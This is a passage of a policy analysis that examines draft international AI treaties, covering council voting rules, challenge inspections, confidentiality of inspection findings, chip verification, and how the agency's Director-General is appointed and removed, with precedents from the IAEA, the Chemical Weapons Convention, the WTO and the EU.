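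The argument from realism is stronger than the argument from speed. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let thirteen other governments decide whether its largest data centres may operate. The argument from speed holds only when the two countries agree, because they can then change a rule quickly. When they disagree, a fifteen-member council that decides by majority would be faster, since it can outvote whichever of them objects.

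The voting rule also discourages the council's expected growth. Every new member gets a veto, so a council of five would need all five governments to agree, instead of two. The United States and China can each refuse to admit a new country, and admitting one would give it the power to block them. An enlarged council would probably need a different voting rule, which the draft doesn't provide.

Neither founding member can use the November council against the other, but nothing in the council's composition stops them from using it together against everyone else. For example, they could approve exemptions for American and Chinese companies and turn down similar requests from Japanese or French ones. Their rivalry makes a general conspiracy unlikely, but both benefit if no third country catches up.

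Taiwan is an extreme case under either draft. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Both drafts suggest that it follow the rules and accept inspections without signing, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. It would then have obligations but no vote, even in the September draft's conference.

### Whether the drafts copy the IAEA's board

Both MIRI drafts name the IAEA's Board of Governors as a model for their councils. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members' General Conference elects the other 22, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a survey by the Oxford research organisation Forethought. Its author spent about twenty hours on it, relied partly on conversations with language models, and dates the IAEA to 1946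 instead of 1957, so the survey is more useful for broad patterns than for details.

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board fills the thirteen seats each year. It first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of nuclear raw materials. If any of eight world regions is not represented among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced country from that region. The Statute doesn't assign these seats to named countries, so in principle a country that falls behind can lose its place to one that has moved ahead. India has a designated seat although it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

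The Board applies the test of technical advancement by vote, so a majority can set it aside for political reasons. This happened in 1977, when the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry. The majority objected to apartheid, and few people today would regret the decision.

The September draft copies the IAEA Board's procedure fairly accurately for its own council. In both bodies each member has one vote, two thirds of the members make a quorum, most decisions take a majority, and choosing the Director-General takes a two-thirds vote. The draft leaves out the two-thirds vote that the Board needs on the budget. The council only recommends a budget, and can do so by simple majority.

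The claims about who sits on the council are much less accurate. Both drafts refer to the "NPT's Board of Governors", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no board. The Board belongs to the IAEA, which is thirteen years older than the treaty. The September commentary also quotes the IAEA Statute's rule about the most advanced country in each region as a precedent for its ten elected seats, but that rule governs designated seats. The draft distributes seats by region without considering technological advancement, so nothing in it would favour the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, over a country with no AI industry.

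The five permanent seats have no counterpart in the IAEA either. The drafters justify them by arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered from the start without the five original nuclear powers as central partners. But China and France didn't join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

The September council is much closer to the UN Security Council, which also has fifteen members, five of them permanent and ten elected for two years, with half the elected seats changing each year. The Security Council requires nine votes and gives each permanent member a veto on matters of substance. The September draft removes the veto and lowers the threshold to eight votes, or possibly six. The November council has two members who must agree on everything, so it has almost nothing in common with a 35-member board that votes by majority. The drafters seem to have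 kept the sentence about the Board after replacing the council it described.

In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, by nineteen votes to three with eleven abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution but could not block it, whereas either could have vetoed a similar text in the Security Council. Because the Board counts only votes for and against, the resolution would still have passed by seventeen votes to three if two of the nineteen had abstained, but it would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of all 35 members.

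### Boards in the other designs

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) contains the only other design here with detailed voting numbers. It proposes an assembly with weighted votes. Countries with advanced AI get 100 base votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. A middle tier of countries gets 50 each, plus more for population, and all other countries get 25 each. Companies and civil society groups share 200 votes. Critical decisions need two thirds of all votes, and procedural ones need a simple majority.

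At first sight the system favours the AI powers, but the base votes alone do the reverse. Suppose there were five countries in the top tier, 45 in the middle and 140 at the bottom:

(5 × 100) + (45 × 50) + (140 × 25) + 200 = 6,450 votes

The five leading countries would have 500 votes, or about 8% of the total, and the bottom tier would have 54%. To block a critical decision, the five would need more than a third of all votes. Leaving aside the middle tier's population bonus, each of them would need about 500 extra votes, five times its base allocation. The leading countries' power therefore depends almost entirely on the formula for extra votes, which Christoph's rules for the assembly don't include. Whoever writes it will decide whether those countries run the organisation or lose every important vote.

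Christoph also guards against domination by banning any member or coalition from exercising more than 40% of the voting power. Taken literally, this makes decisions impossible, because even a procedural vote needs more than half the votes, and any group that supplies them is a coalition of sorts. The cap presumably applies only to formal alliances, in which case members can avoid it by not declaring one. A bloc within the cap can still block every critical decision, because blocking one takes just over a third of the votes.

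IAIGO's executive council would consist of leading AI countries, business leaders and rotating members from other regions. It would decide by qualified majority (more than a simple majority), and no member would have a veto. The description of the council doesn't specify the number of seats or the size of that majority. The seats for business leaders are a worry because the council enforces the rules, so a company with a seat could vote on penalties for its competitors.

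CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a conference of all the signatories and, under a separate safety protocol, a political council. The council would set the risk thresholds, choose what the joint laboratory works on, decide on enforcement and amend the protocol. The paper calls for a "legitimate and globally representative process" but does not specify how the council's seats would be allocated or its votes counted. The omission is forgivable in a discussion paper that asks for further work, but it leaves open who would control nearly all the powers in the design. A core group of countries might adopt the protocol first and would then be well placed to write voting rules that suit it.

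The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* describes what the international institutions it proposes must achieve, mainly surviving rivalry between states. It does not cover board seats or voting rules.

A campaign proposal called *Harnessing AI* has the most unusual assembly. Citizens would directly elect a fifth of the delegates, and a random draw would choose another 5%. The United States and China could join at any time, but the first to join would have its membership suspended until the other joined. This is a good way to keep one superpower from shaping the organisation while its rival is absent. Superpowers and early joiners would also get temporary voting advantages. These would need a fixed end date, or a rule that lets the other members end them, because countries rarely give up extra votes voluntarily.

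### Attracting powerful states and protecting weak ones

Voting rules have to persuade powerful countries to join without letting them dominate weaker ones. Forethought summarises the research as a choice among three systems. Unanimity makes joining safe, because nobody can outvote a member, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is faster but exposes the minority to exploitation. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but disadvantages weaker ones, and members tend to comply less. Of 266 international organisations in the decades after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Security organisations lean towards unanimity, so the November draft is the more conventional of the two MIRI texts on voting.

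The survey's examples suggest that powerful states accept equal votes mainly in bodies that have little power over them. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the major powers made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. Western governments accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, because it was mostly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave. The September draft combines equal votes with binding decisions about a technology that governments regard as vital to their security. Given this record, the United States and China would probably insist on a veto before signing.

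The United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. Forethought also blames this on the lack of weighted votes, but that explanation is too simple. The American government signed a revised agreement in 1994 that gave groups of states with different interests separate power to block decisions, and the Senate never approved it. A country's legislature may still reject a treaty whose voting rules satisfied its diplomats.

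Weak states have a different complaint. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on decisions. It also cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The survey is weak evidence of exclusion, since some of the other 34 may have disagreed with the texts. But the complaint does apply to the November draft, which would require a small country to declare its chips, admit inspectors and restrict its researchers under rules it could not vote on.

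The WTO seems to offer such countries the best protection. Its members decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. The rules allow a vote when consensus fails, but members almost never hold one. In July 2014 India held up a customs agreement that nearly all the others wanted, and it gave way only in November, after getting better terms on its food stockpiles. A much smaller country has the same right to object, but it may depend for trade, aid or military protection on the countries it would have to defy.

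Powerful countries can also escape a veto by leaving the organization. When some members of GATT objected to new commitments in the early 1990s, the major traders agreed to withdraw and set up the WTO under a new treaty. The others could accept the new terms or lose their trading rights with the largest economies. The United States and China could similarly leave and replace an AI agency that frustrated them both, so a veto protects a small country only while the large ones want to stay.

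Most laws in the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 members, that means at least fifteen governments. The 55% rule stops a few large countries from deciding alone, and the 65% rule stops many small countries from outvoting the large ones. Blocking a law also takes at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population, far more than the 35% it takes to block, but they still need a fourth country, even if it is Malta, which has about a thousandth of the population. Even the EU still requires unanimity for most decisions on tax and security.

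An AI agency could use a double majority too, but population would be an odd measure of a country's stake in AI, and computing power would heavily favor the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If decisions needed members with 65% of that power, the United States could block any decision alone while China could block almost none, so China would not sign.

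Naming both countries would be simpler. The September council could keep its fifteen seats and require the consent of the United States, China and seven of the other thirteen members. Nine governments would then have to agree before the council acted, and either superpower or any seven of the others could stop it. Neither superpower would risk being outvoted on its own data centres, and the two could no longer run the agency for their own benefit. A guilty superpower could still block action against itself, as it can in the November draft. The new drawback is that seven smaller countries could hold up a measure that both superpowers thought urgent, so the rule would suit exemptions and permanent changes to the threshold better than emergency orders.

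## Checking what inspectors may see and whom they may tell

An inspector checking a data centre for forbidden training has to look at what its owner most wants to keep secret. It holds model weights and training code, which contains methods that competitors would pay for. It may also store patient records for a hospital or run simulations for the armed forces. An inspector who sees enough to rule out a secret training run has probably also seen something useful to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service.

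An inspector needs a storage device or a network connection to steal weights, but can memorize a training method. A competent engineer could describe the transformer, for example, in a few pages. Searching bags at the exit would protect only the weights, so an agreement also needs rules about who gets in, what they look at and who reads their reports.

### A challenge inspection step by step

Both MIRI drafts provide for continuous monitoring of declared data centres. Challenge inspections under Article X are for sites where a member suspects cheating, for example if Australia had evidence of an unregistered cluster of chips in a warehouse in Brazil.

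Australia takes its evidence to the executive council, which can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" but doesn't specify what counts as credible. The September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, requires a majority of the council to approve the inspection, while the November agreement by Scher and colleagues requires both the United States and China to agree to it.

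Once the council calls the inspection, Brazil has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials from any member's government may search people and vehicles leaving it. The rule that both sides approve the inspectors doesn't clearly cover these officials, so Australian agents could apparently search Brazilian engineers' laptops at the gate. They might catch someone carrying out chips, but not someone sending files over the internet, where a 140-gigabyte model takes about 45 seconds to send at 25 gigabits a second.

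Brazil and Australia must each approve the inspection team, and the agency keeps lists of acceptable inspectors for this purpose. The September text requires the inspectors to be agency officials, while the November text requires only "inspectors", who could be on loan from a government. The inspectors must take "absolute care" with Brazil's sensitive information and pass on to the council only what is pertinent to the agreement. Neither text specifies who decides what is pertinent or what happens to notes about everything else, and neither limits how long the inspectors may stay.

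A country can receive at most twenty challenge inspections a year. This flat limit protects large countries much better than small ones. Inspectors could visit each data centre ten times a year in a country that has two, but the same twenty visits would have to cover far more sites in the United States. The IAEA's older safeguards rules, from 1965, instead tie the maximum number of routine inspections of a reactor to the amount of nuclear material (IAEA 2026). A reactor with very little material gets none, one with more gets up to twelve a year, and above a certain amount inspectors have access at all times. An AI treaty could tie its limit to the number of chips in the same way.

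The council can also change the limit, by majority vote in the September draft and by consensus in the November draft. Under the September draft, a majority that wanted to harass a rival could approve the twentieth inspection and then vote to allow a twenty-first.

### The chemical weapons rule that the drafts reverse

Both drafts describe this procedure as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and quote its rule that any member may request a challenge inspection. The quotation leaves out that member's right "to have this inspection conducted anywhere without delay".

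Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the council's members (31 of 41) vote to stop it within twelve hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the country that made the request nor the country facing inspection takes part in the decision.

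The MIRI drafts reverse this default by allowing an inspection only if the council votes for it. They also let the accuser and the accused vote if they sit on the council. The September draft's council needs eight of its fifteen members to start an inspection, whereas under the convention's rule it would need twelve to stop one.

The drafts' default protects better against harassment, because a hostile country first has to persuade others, while the convention's protects better against a council that shields its friends. Under the convention, the council deals with harassment mostly afterwards, by reviewing whether the requesting country abused its right and considering whether to make it pay some of the costs.

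Experience is little help in choosing between them. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first two decades, so in that time its permissive rule led to no harassment but also exposed no cheating. The temptation to abuse requests may also be greater with AI, because holding up a competitor's most valuable model for a week could be worth far more than the cost of the inspection.

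The drafts are stricter than the convention about how quickly inspectors must get access, probably rightly. The convention requires only twelve hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, but the country can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That delay matters less for chemicals, which can leave traces in soil for much longer, than for training logs, which an operator can delete in minutes.

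Two of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on inspectors would improve either MIRI draft. Its annex on Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX bars nationals of the requesting country and of the inspected country from the team. Under its *General Rules of Verification*, a country may reject proposed inspectors in advance but can't remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. The MIRI drafts have no such cut-off, so Brazil could perhaps withdraw its approval of every name on the list as soon as the council called an inspection, using a protection against spies to keep all inspectors out.

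### When a council member blocks an inspection of its own sites

The November text's consensus rule gives the United States and China each a veto over inspections of its own territory. If China suspected a secret project in Nevada, the American member of the council could block an inspection. Either country could also block inspections of an ally, and a third country with evidence against one of them could only request an inspection.

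Scher and colleagues fill this gap with a second system. The United States and China each run an independent verification effort, which builds on their existing intelligence services and receives everything the technical body learns. Members also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and not to hide their activities from it. China could therefore photograph the site in Nevada, measure its heat and look for unexplained electricity use without asking the council.

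This works best for very large sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, which is enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit within weeks. The independent efforts may therefore fail on sites that are small enough to hide but large enough to break the main rule. A challenge inspection would be most useful for these sites.

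The veto is meant to protect military secrets, but using it would arouse suspicion. A government might have an innocent reason, such as a code-breaking centre in the same building, but its rival would have no good way to tell. The rival could accept the uncertainty or attack under Article XII, which allows attacks based on "credible evidence", so the veto could make a military strike more likely.

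The September text avoids this problem because no country alone can block an inspection of itself. But the United States and China would have to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into their most sensitive buildings. Both would want firm limits on what the inspectors could see.

### Shielding secrets during an inspection

The usual compromise is managed access, which lets a country shield its secrets as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check.

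Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's 1997 model agreement, a country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangement must not prevent the agency from providing credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2017). So intrusive inspections can attract wide support when the rules protect secrets, although many of the signatories have little nuclear industry to inspect.

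Countries can add details in their own law. The U.S. Code requires a separate notice for each IAEA visit of this kind and requires the team to show credentials at the entrance. It also excludes financial data from the inspection unless the protocol requires otherwise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention describes the practice in more detail. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors pick buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover. Inspectors may not record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation or keep material that later turns out to be irrelevant.

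Some of these methods would fail in a data centre. Logging off the computers hides the evidence as well as the secrets, because the suspected violation is a computation. Covering a rack of chips makes little sense if the inspector needs to know what the chips are doing. Random selection and the ban on keeping irrelevant material would work better there.

Article X of the MIRI drafts does not provide for managed access, only the general duty of care. The nearest equivalent, in Article VII on routine monitoring, allows more automated checks and less physical access at sites that matter for national security. This would cover a military computing centre but might not cover a Korean chip designer with valuable trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair.

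### Who receives what the inspectors learn

Article IV contains the drafts' most concrete protections, which apply to training runs that members declare in advance. Agency staff may look at the training data only under supervision, with a log of their access and protections against copying. The November text also forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the training facility. The corresponding article of the September text has no such rule.

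But Article IV also lets the technical body request checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, including the finished model. Because the agency can ask for the weights openly, a dishonest inspector doesn't need to smuggle them out on a drive. The ban on removing data appears only in the article on declared training, so it may not cover a challenge inspection.

In the November text, Article X(4) undoes much of this protection. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including inspection results and monitoring data, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Under Article X(3), inspectors are to pass on only what is pertinent, but this limit helps only while they are collecting information, because both governments receive whatever the inspectors bring back to the agency.

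A hypothetical Japanese drug company wants to train a model on ten years of unpublished laboratory results. The run needs 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it falls in the range that requires approval. The company must report all its training code and give agency staff access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site to approve the run. During training, the technical body asks for a checkpoint and writes a report on how the model works.

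The United States and China both receive the report, along with any code and data the agency has kept. Both countries have drug companies that compete with the Japanese one. Under Article X(4), the sharing is for verification, but the article doesn't forbid other uses or require the two governments to delete anything. If an American company brought out a suspiciously similar drug three years later, Japan would struggle to prove where the idea came from. Japan has no matching right to information about American or Chinese companies, so it can't threaten to do the same in return.

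The weights themselves may be safer, because Article XIII prevents members from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. That conflicts with Article X(4) if a model counts as information. Lawyers often let a specific rule prevail over a general one, which would favour the Japanese company, but the draft should settle the point. The exception in Article XIII doesn't mention training code, data or methods, which may be worth as much as the weights.

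Article IX creates another route for leaks. To check for banned research, the United States and China may interview researchers and place their own auditors in selected organisations in other countries. In the September text, the interviewers and auditors come from the agency.

The argument for sharing everything is serious, because a Director-General who could choose what to pass on could hide a violation by a favoured country, and neither the United States nor China would trust a summary prepared by someone else. This justifies giving the two countries full access to each other's records, but it is a much weaker reason to give them full access to Japan's, especially when the agency has found nothing wrong.

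The September text is closer to a sensible rule. The agency shares no information about a declared training run unless it decides that the run violates the treaty, and then it gives all members enough information to judge for themselves. A false accusation would still send a company's secrets to every member, including its competitors' governments. The text could require a review before the agency releases the information.

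### The IAEA's confidentiality rules

Both drafts quote a confidentiality clause from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the standard text for countries without nuclear weapons, better known as INFCIRC/153. The clause, in paragraph 5, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and the drafts copy it almost word for word into Article X.

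Article X(4) of the November text is close to the opposite of the rule its drafters cite as a precedent. They leave out the next part of the paragraph they cite, which forbids the agency to communicate what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. Under this rule the United States, for example, has no standing right to the raw records of inspections in Japan.

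Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute places a similar duty on individuals. The Director General and staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector can still report a violation to a superior. Such a rule restrains the staff of an AI agency only if the agency itself is supposed to keep secrets. Under the November text, sending the Japanese company's code to Beijing through official channels would be part of an employee's job.

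Even the IAEA's rules work imperfectly. Its Board has 35 members, and journalists often obtain the Board's confidential reports within hours. But these reports contain far less than an inspector's notes, so the rules still limit the damage from leaks.

### Spying in Iraq and accusations from Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and it depended heavily on their intelligence services for information. In 1996 it began listening to Iraqi communications itself, to find out how officials were hiding weapons from its teams.

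In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the UN agency's knowledge. Technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. It was also obstructing their work, and most other governments had treated the accusation as an excuse for that.

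The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. UNSCOM's successor put its inspectors on the UN's own payroll to make them less dependent on governments. Both MIRI drafts cite UNSCOM as a precedent for military action against a country that resists inspection, but they leave out the spying when they discuss the case. The November text would routinely give two intelligence services the inspectors' findings, whereas in Iraq an intelligence service had to abuse the inspections to get what it wanted.

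The Iranian case is much less clear. In June 2025, Iranian media published documents they described as captured Israeli files, and officials cited them as proof that the IAEA had passed confidential information to Israel. The IAEA denied this, and outsiders have not confirmed that the documents show what Iran claims. Israel attacked Iran that month and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Iranian officials also accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack with its critical reports, which is a complaint about its judgement, not about spying. They continued to accuse the agency in 2026.

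Iran had a motive to discredit the inspectors, who had just found it in breach of its obligations. It also had some reason for suspicion, since the IAEA openly uses intelligence from member states and Iran couldn't see whether the agency gave them information in return. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had counted before the attacks.

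A false accusation can therefore end inspections, so confidentiality rules also need to produce evidence that an AI agency can use to defend itself. The agency could, for example, log everyone who opens a file and let the inspected country's own experts examine the log. Article IV requires logs when staff consult training data, but Article X does not require them when the agency sends the results to the US and Chinese governments.

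### Checking chips while revealing less

The best way to keep inspectors from passing on secrets is to let them check compliance without seeing the secrets. Two reports from 2025 examine how to do this, one by Mauricio Baker and colleagues and the other by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

Some methods measure a data centre from outside the chips. Training a large model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors can restrict or monitor those connections, and check power use, without reading the data the chips process. Other methods use security features inside the chip, which could produce a signed record of the chip's work that the owner can't forge.

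A third approach is to repeat a small part of the work. The operator keeps a record of everything the chips do and gives inspectors a hash of each segment, which is a short digital fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors pick some segments at random. A computer that both sides trust, inside the data centre, repeats the calculations and reports only whether the results match. If the operator has falsified a share f of the segments and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

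chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for forbidden training and falsifies their records. Then the falsified fraction f is about 1%, and checking 300 random segments gives a 95% chance of detection. The inspectors never see the weights or the customers' data. The method works only if the records cover every chip, so inspectors still have to count the chips and check that none has a hidden connection.

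Most of these verification tools aren't ready. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent methods, three based on hardware and three on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But they warn that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic and think many agreements could be verifiable without speculative advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months, but they knew of no significant progress in the year or more since that estimate. Until such tools mature, they expect that verification will require either on-site inspectors or switching the chips off. The members of an early agreement would therefore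 depend on the most revealing method of inspection when they trusted each other least.

Monitoring equipment can also be used to spy, as it was in Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country examine inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. For AI, a country would probably need to go further and take some devices apart. The agency could bring several identical monitors and let the country choose one at random to dismantle, and the inspectors would install the others.

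## Checking how the head and staff are chosen, kept independent and removed

Limits on inspections and secrecy rules work only if the agency's staff follow them. The staff answer to a Director-General, who can also change the training threshold for thirty days. The Director-General or the staff may secretly work for one government or company. A government may also get an honest Director-General dismissed for doing the job, for example after an awkward inspection report.

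If the council can dismiss the head easily, it can remove a corrupt one quickly, but a powerful member can also threaten an honest one. The best compromise is probably to let members start a dismissal but require them to prove misconduct to someone independent.

### What a complete clause contains

The table lists what a treaty should settle about the head and staff, and what each MIRI draft provides in Article III, which sets up the agency.

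| Subject | What the treaty should settle | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head, and by what vote | Council, by two thirds | Council, by consensus |
| Term | Its length and any renewal | Four years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
| Removal | The grounds, the vote and a hearing | Two thirds; no grounds or hearing | Consensus; no grounds or hearing |
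| Independence | An oath and a ban on outside instructions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private interests | Disclosure, and which shares staff must sell | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cooling-off | A gap between working for the agency and for those it polices | Nothing | Nothing |
| Immunity | Which acts it covers and who can lift it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Appeals | An independent tribunal for staff | Nothing | Nothing |

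Some of these gaps are harmless. The IAEA's Statute leaves the terms for hiring and dismissing staff to regulations made by its Board, and an AI agency could deal with oaths and declarations of shareholdings in the same way. But staff regulations bind only employees, so a promise by governments not to put pressure on the staff has to be in the treaty. The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention both contain such a promise. The September draft copies the convention's organs but omits this promise.

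The other texts offer little to compare. The 2023 compute-cap treaty creates no agency, and the executive summary of *A Narrow Path* sets no rules for the people who would run its institutions.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, so that it would run until May 2005. But in March 2002 the United States asked the executive council to call for his resignation, accusing him of managing money poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He said it wanted him out because of his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have sent his inspectors there while the United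 States was preparing for war.

Seventeen council members supported the motion, five opposed it and eighteen abstained. It failed because it needed two thirds of all the council's members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the countries taking part voted to dismiss him. That was enough because, according to Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, the motion there needed only two thirds of the members present and voting, which leaves out abstentions.

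The convention has no rule on dismissing a Director-General, so Bustani argued that members couldn't do it. He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) set the dismissal aside. The tribunal accepted that the members had called the session properly, but found their stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. It reasoned that if members could dismiss a head at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, it said, but only after the head had a chance to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal did not decide whether the American complaints were true or what had really motivated them.

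The organisation had also argued that the tribunal couldn't hear the case, because the decision was political and the head was not a member of staff. The tribunal rejected both arguments, but a new agency could avoid such a dispute by naming a tribunal in the head's contract. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, decided to do this in 1999.

Bustani won his lost salary up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in legal costs. He hadn't asked for his job back, and by then a successor had held it for about a year. The organisation paid the award, so the government that had demanded his dismissal got what it wanted at little cost.

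One weakness of the ruling is that it treats the head mainly as an employee. *Casenote*, an article on the case, points out that the position has two sides. A Director-General also has to persuade governments to cooperate, and may become unable to do so without having done anything wrong. A treaty could provide for this by letting a large majority of all the members end the appointment with full compensation. Abstentions should then count against dismissal, so that governments that are afraid to take sides don't help remove the head.

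### How the recall rules would work

Both MIRI drafts let the council recall the Director-General without giving a reason. In one respect this is worse than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no rule on removal, because a tribunal would find it harder to object to a power that a treaty expressly grants.

The 2002 vote shows why the September draft's ambiguity about abstentions matters. The vote was seventeen to five, or 77% in favour, so a two-thirds rule that ignored abstentions would have removed Bustani at the first attempt. Under such a rule, six members of the draft's fifteen-member council could remove the head if two voted against and seven abstained.

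Under the November draft, the United States and China must both agree to a recall, so neither could do alone what the United States did in 2002. But the same rule would protect a Director-General who secretly worked for one of them, since that government could block the recall.

Either government could also use reappointment to put pressure on the head. A Director-General in the third year of a term might want to pause a dangerous American training run but know that the United States could block a second term. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference. In 2005, the United States tried to stop the Board from giving Mohamed ElBaradei a third term after he had disputed its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It gave up after finding little support, but under a consensus rule it could have blocked him alone.

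Consensus can also leave the post empty. The WTO had no Director-General for six months from the end of August 2020 because the United States opposed the candidate most members preferred. Members could not agree on an acting head either. Article III of the MIRI drafts doesn't provide for an acting head, although only the Director-General can make emergency changes to the threshold.

The European Central Bank has a better rule. Its president serves a single eight-year term, so nobody can offer or refuse a renewal. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove the president, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job.

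An AI agency would need a faster process than a court case, since a dishonest Director-General could do a lot of damage in the months a court might take. The council could suspend the Director-General on full pay for sixty days while a deputy took over and a panel of judges heard the charges. Members could abuse this power too, so they should have to give written reasons and shouldn't be able to suspend the Director-General again on the same evidence.

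### Staff on loan from their governments

According to the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, "diplomats and technical experts from signatory countries" would staff the agency, "as in other international bodies". The IAEA works somewhat differently. Its staff come from many countries, but most are the agency's own employees, and its Statute forbids them to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside it. A diplomat on loan probably expects their next promotion to come from their home government, which could make them less independent.

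The November draft goes further and puts national representatives inside the technical body. Under Article VIII, each member provides a representative to the research division, and the division decides which lines of AI research to ban. Representatives are supposed to speak for their governments, so a ban on outside instructions would make little sense for this division. The arrangement might be acceptable if the division only gave advice.

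A ban on staff taking outside instructions is hard to enforce. The UN Charter contains one, yet the Soviet Union treated its citizens on the UN staff as its own officials and made them hand over part of their pay. Governments also lend the IAEA some experts and pay their salaries. But a ban gives employees a good reason to refuse an improper request and gives the agency clear grounds for dismissing anyone who complies. The ban would be most useful alongside a rule that the agency itself pays everyone who inspects sites or judges training runs.

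Staff also need some protection from national courts, or a government could prosecute an inspector over an unwelcome report. The usual solution is immunity for official acts, which someone must be able to lift if an employee commits a crime. At the United Nations, the Secretary-General can lift the immunity of staff, and the Security Council can lift that of the Secretary-General. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Director-General lift staff immunity for serious breaches of confidentiality. An AI agency should give someone else the power to lift its Director-General's immunity. Otherwise, a Director-General who stole a model's weights could avoid prosecution by refusing to lift their own immunity.

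Immunity can also harm honest employees. *Jurisdictional immunity of international organisations and rights of their staff* (Ullrich, 2017), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, explains that immunity protects organisations from interference by states but keeps their staff from taking employment disputes to national courts. The European Court of Human Rights allows an exception only if staff have no "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The usual alternative is an internal tribunal. A report for the Council of Europe's administrative tribunal argues that such tribunals can apply general principles of law that outrank the organisation's own staff rules. This would help an employee whose agency had written unfair rules, but only if the agency had accepted a tribunal.

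### Experts who own shares in AI companies

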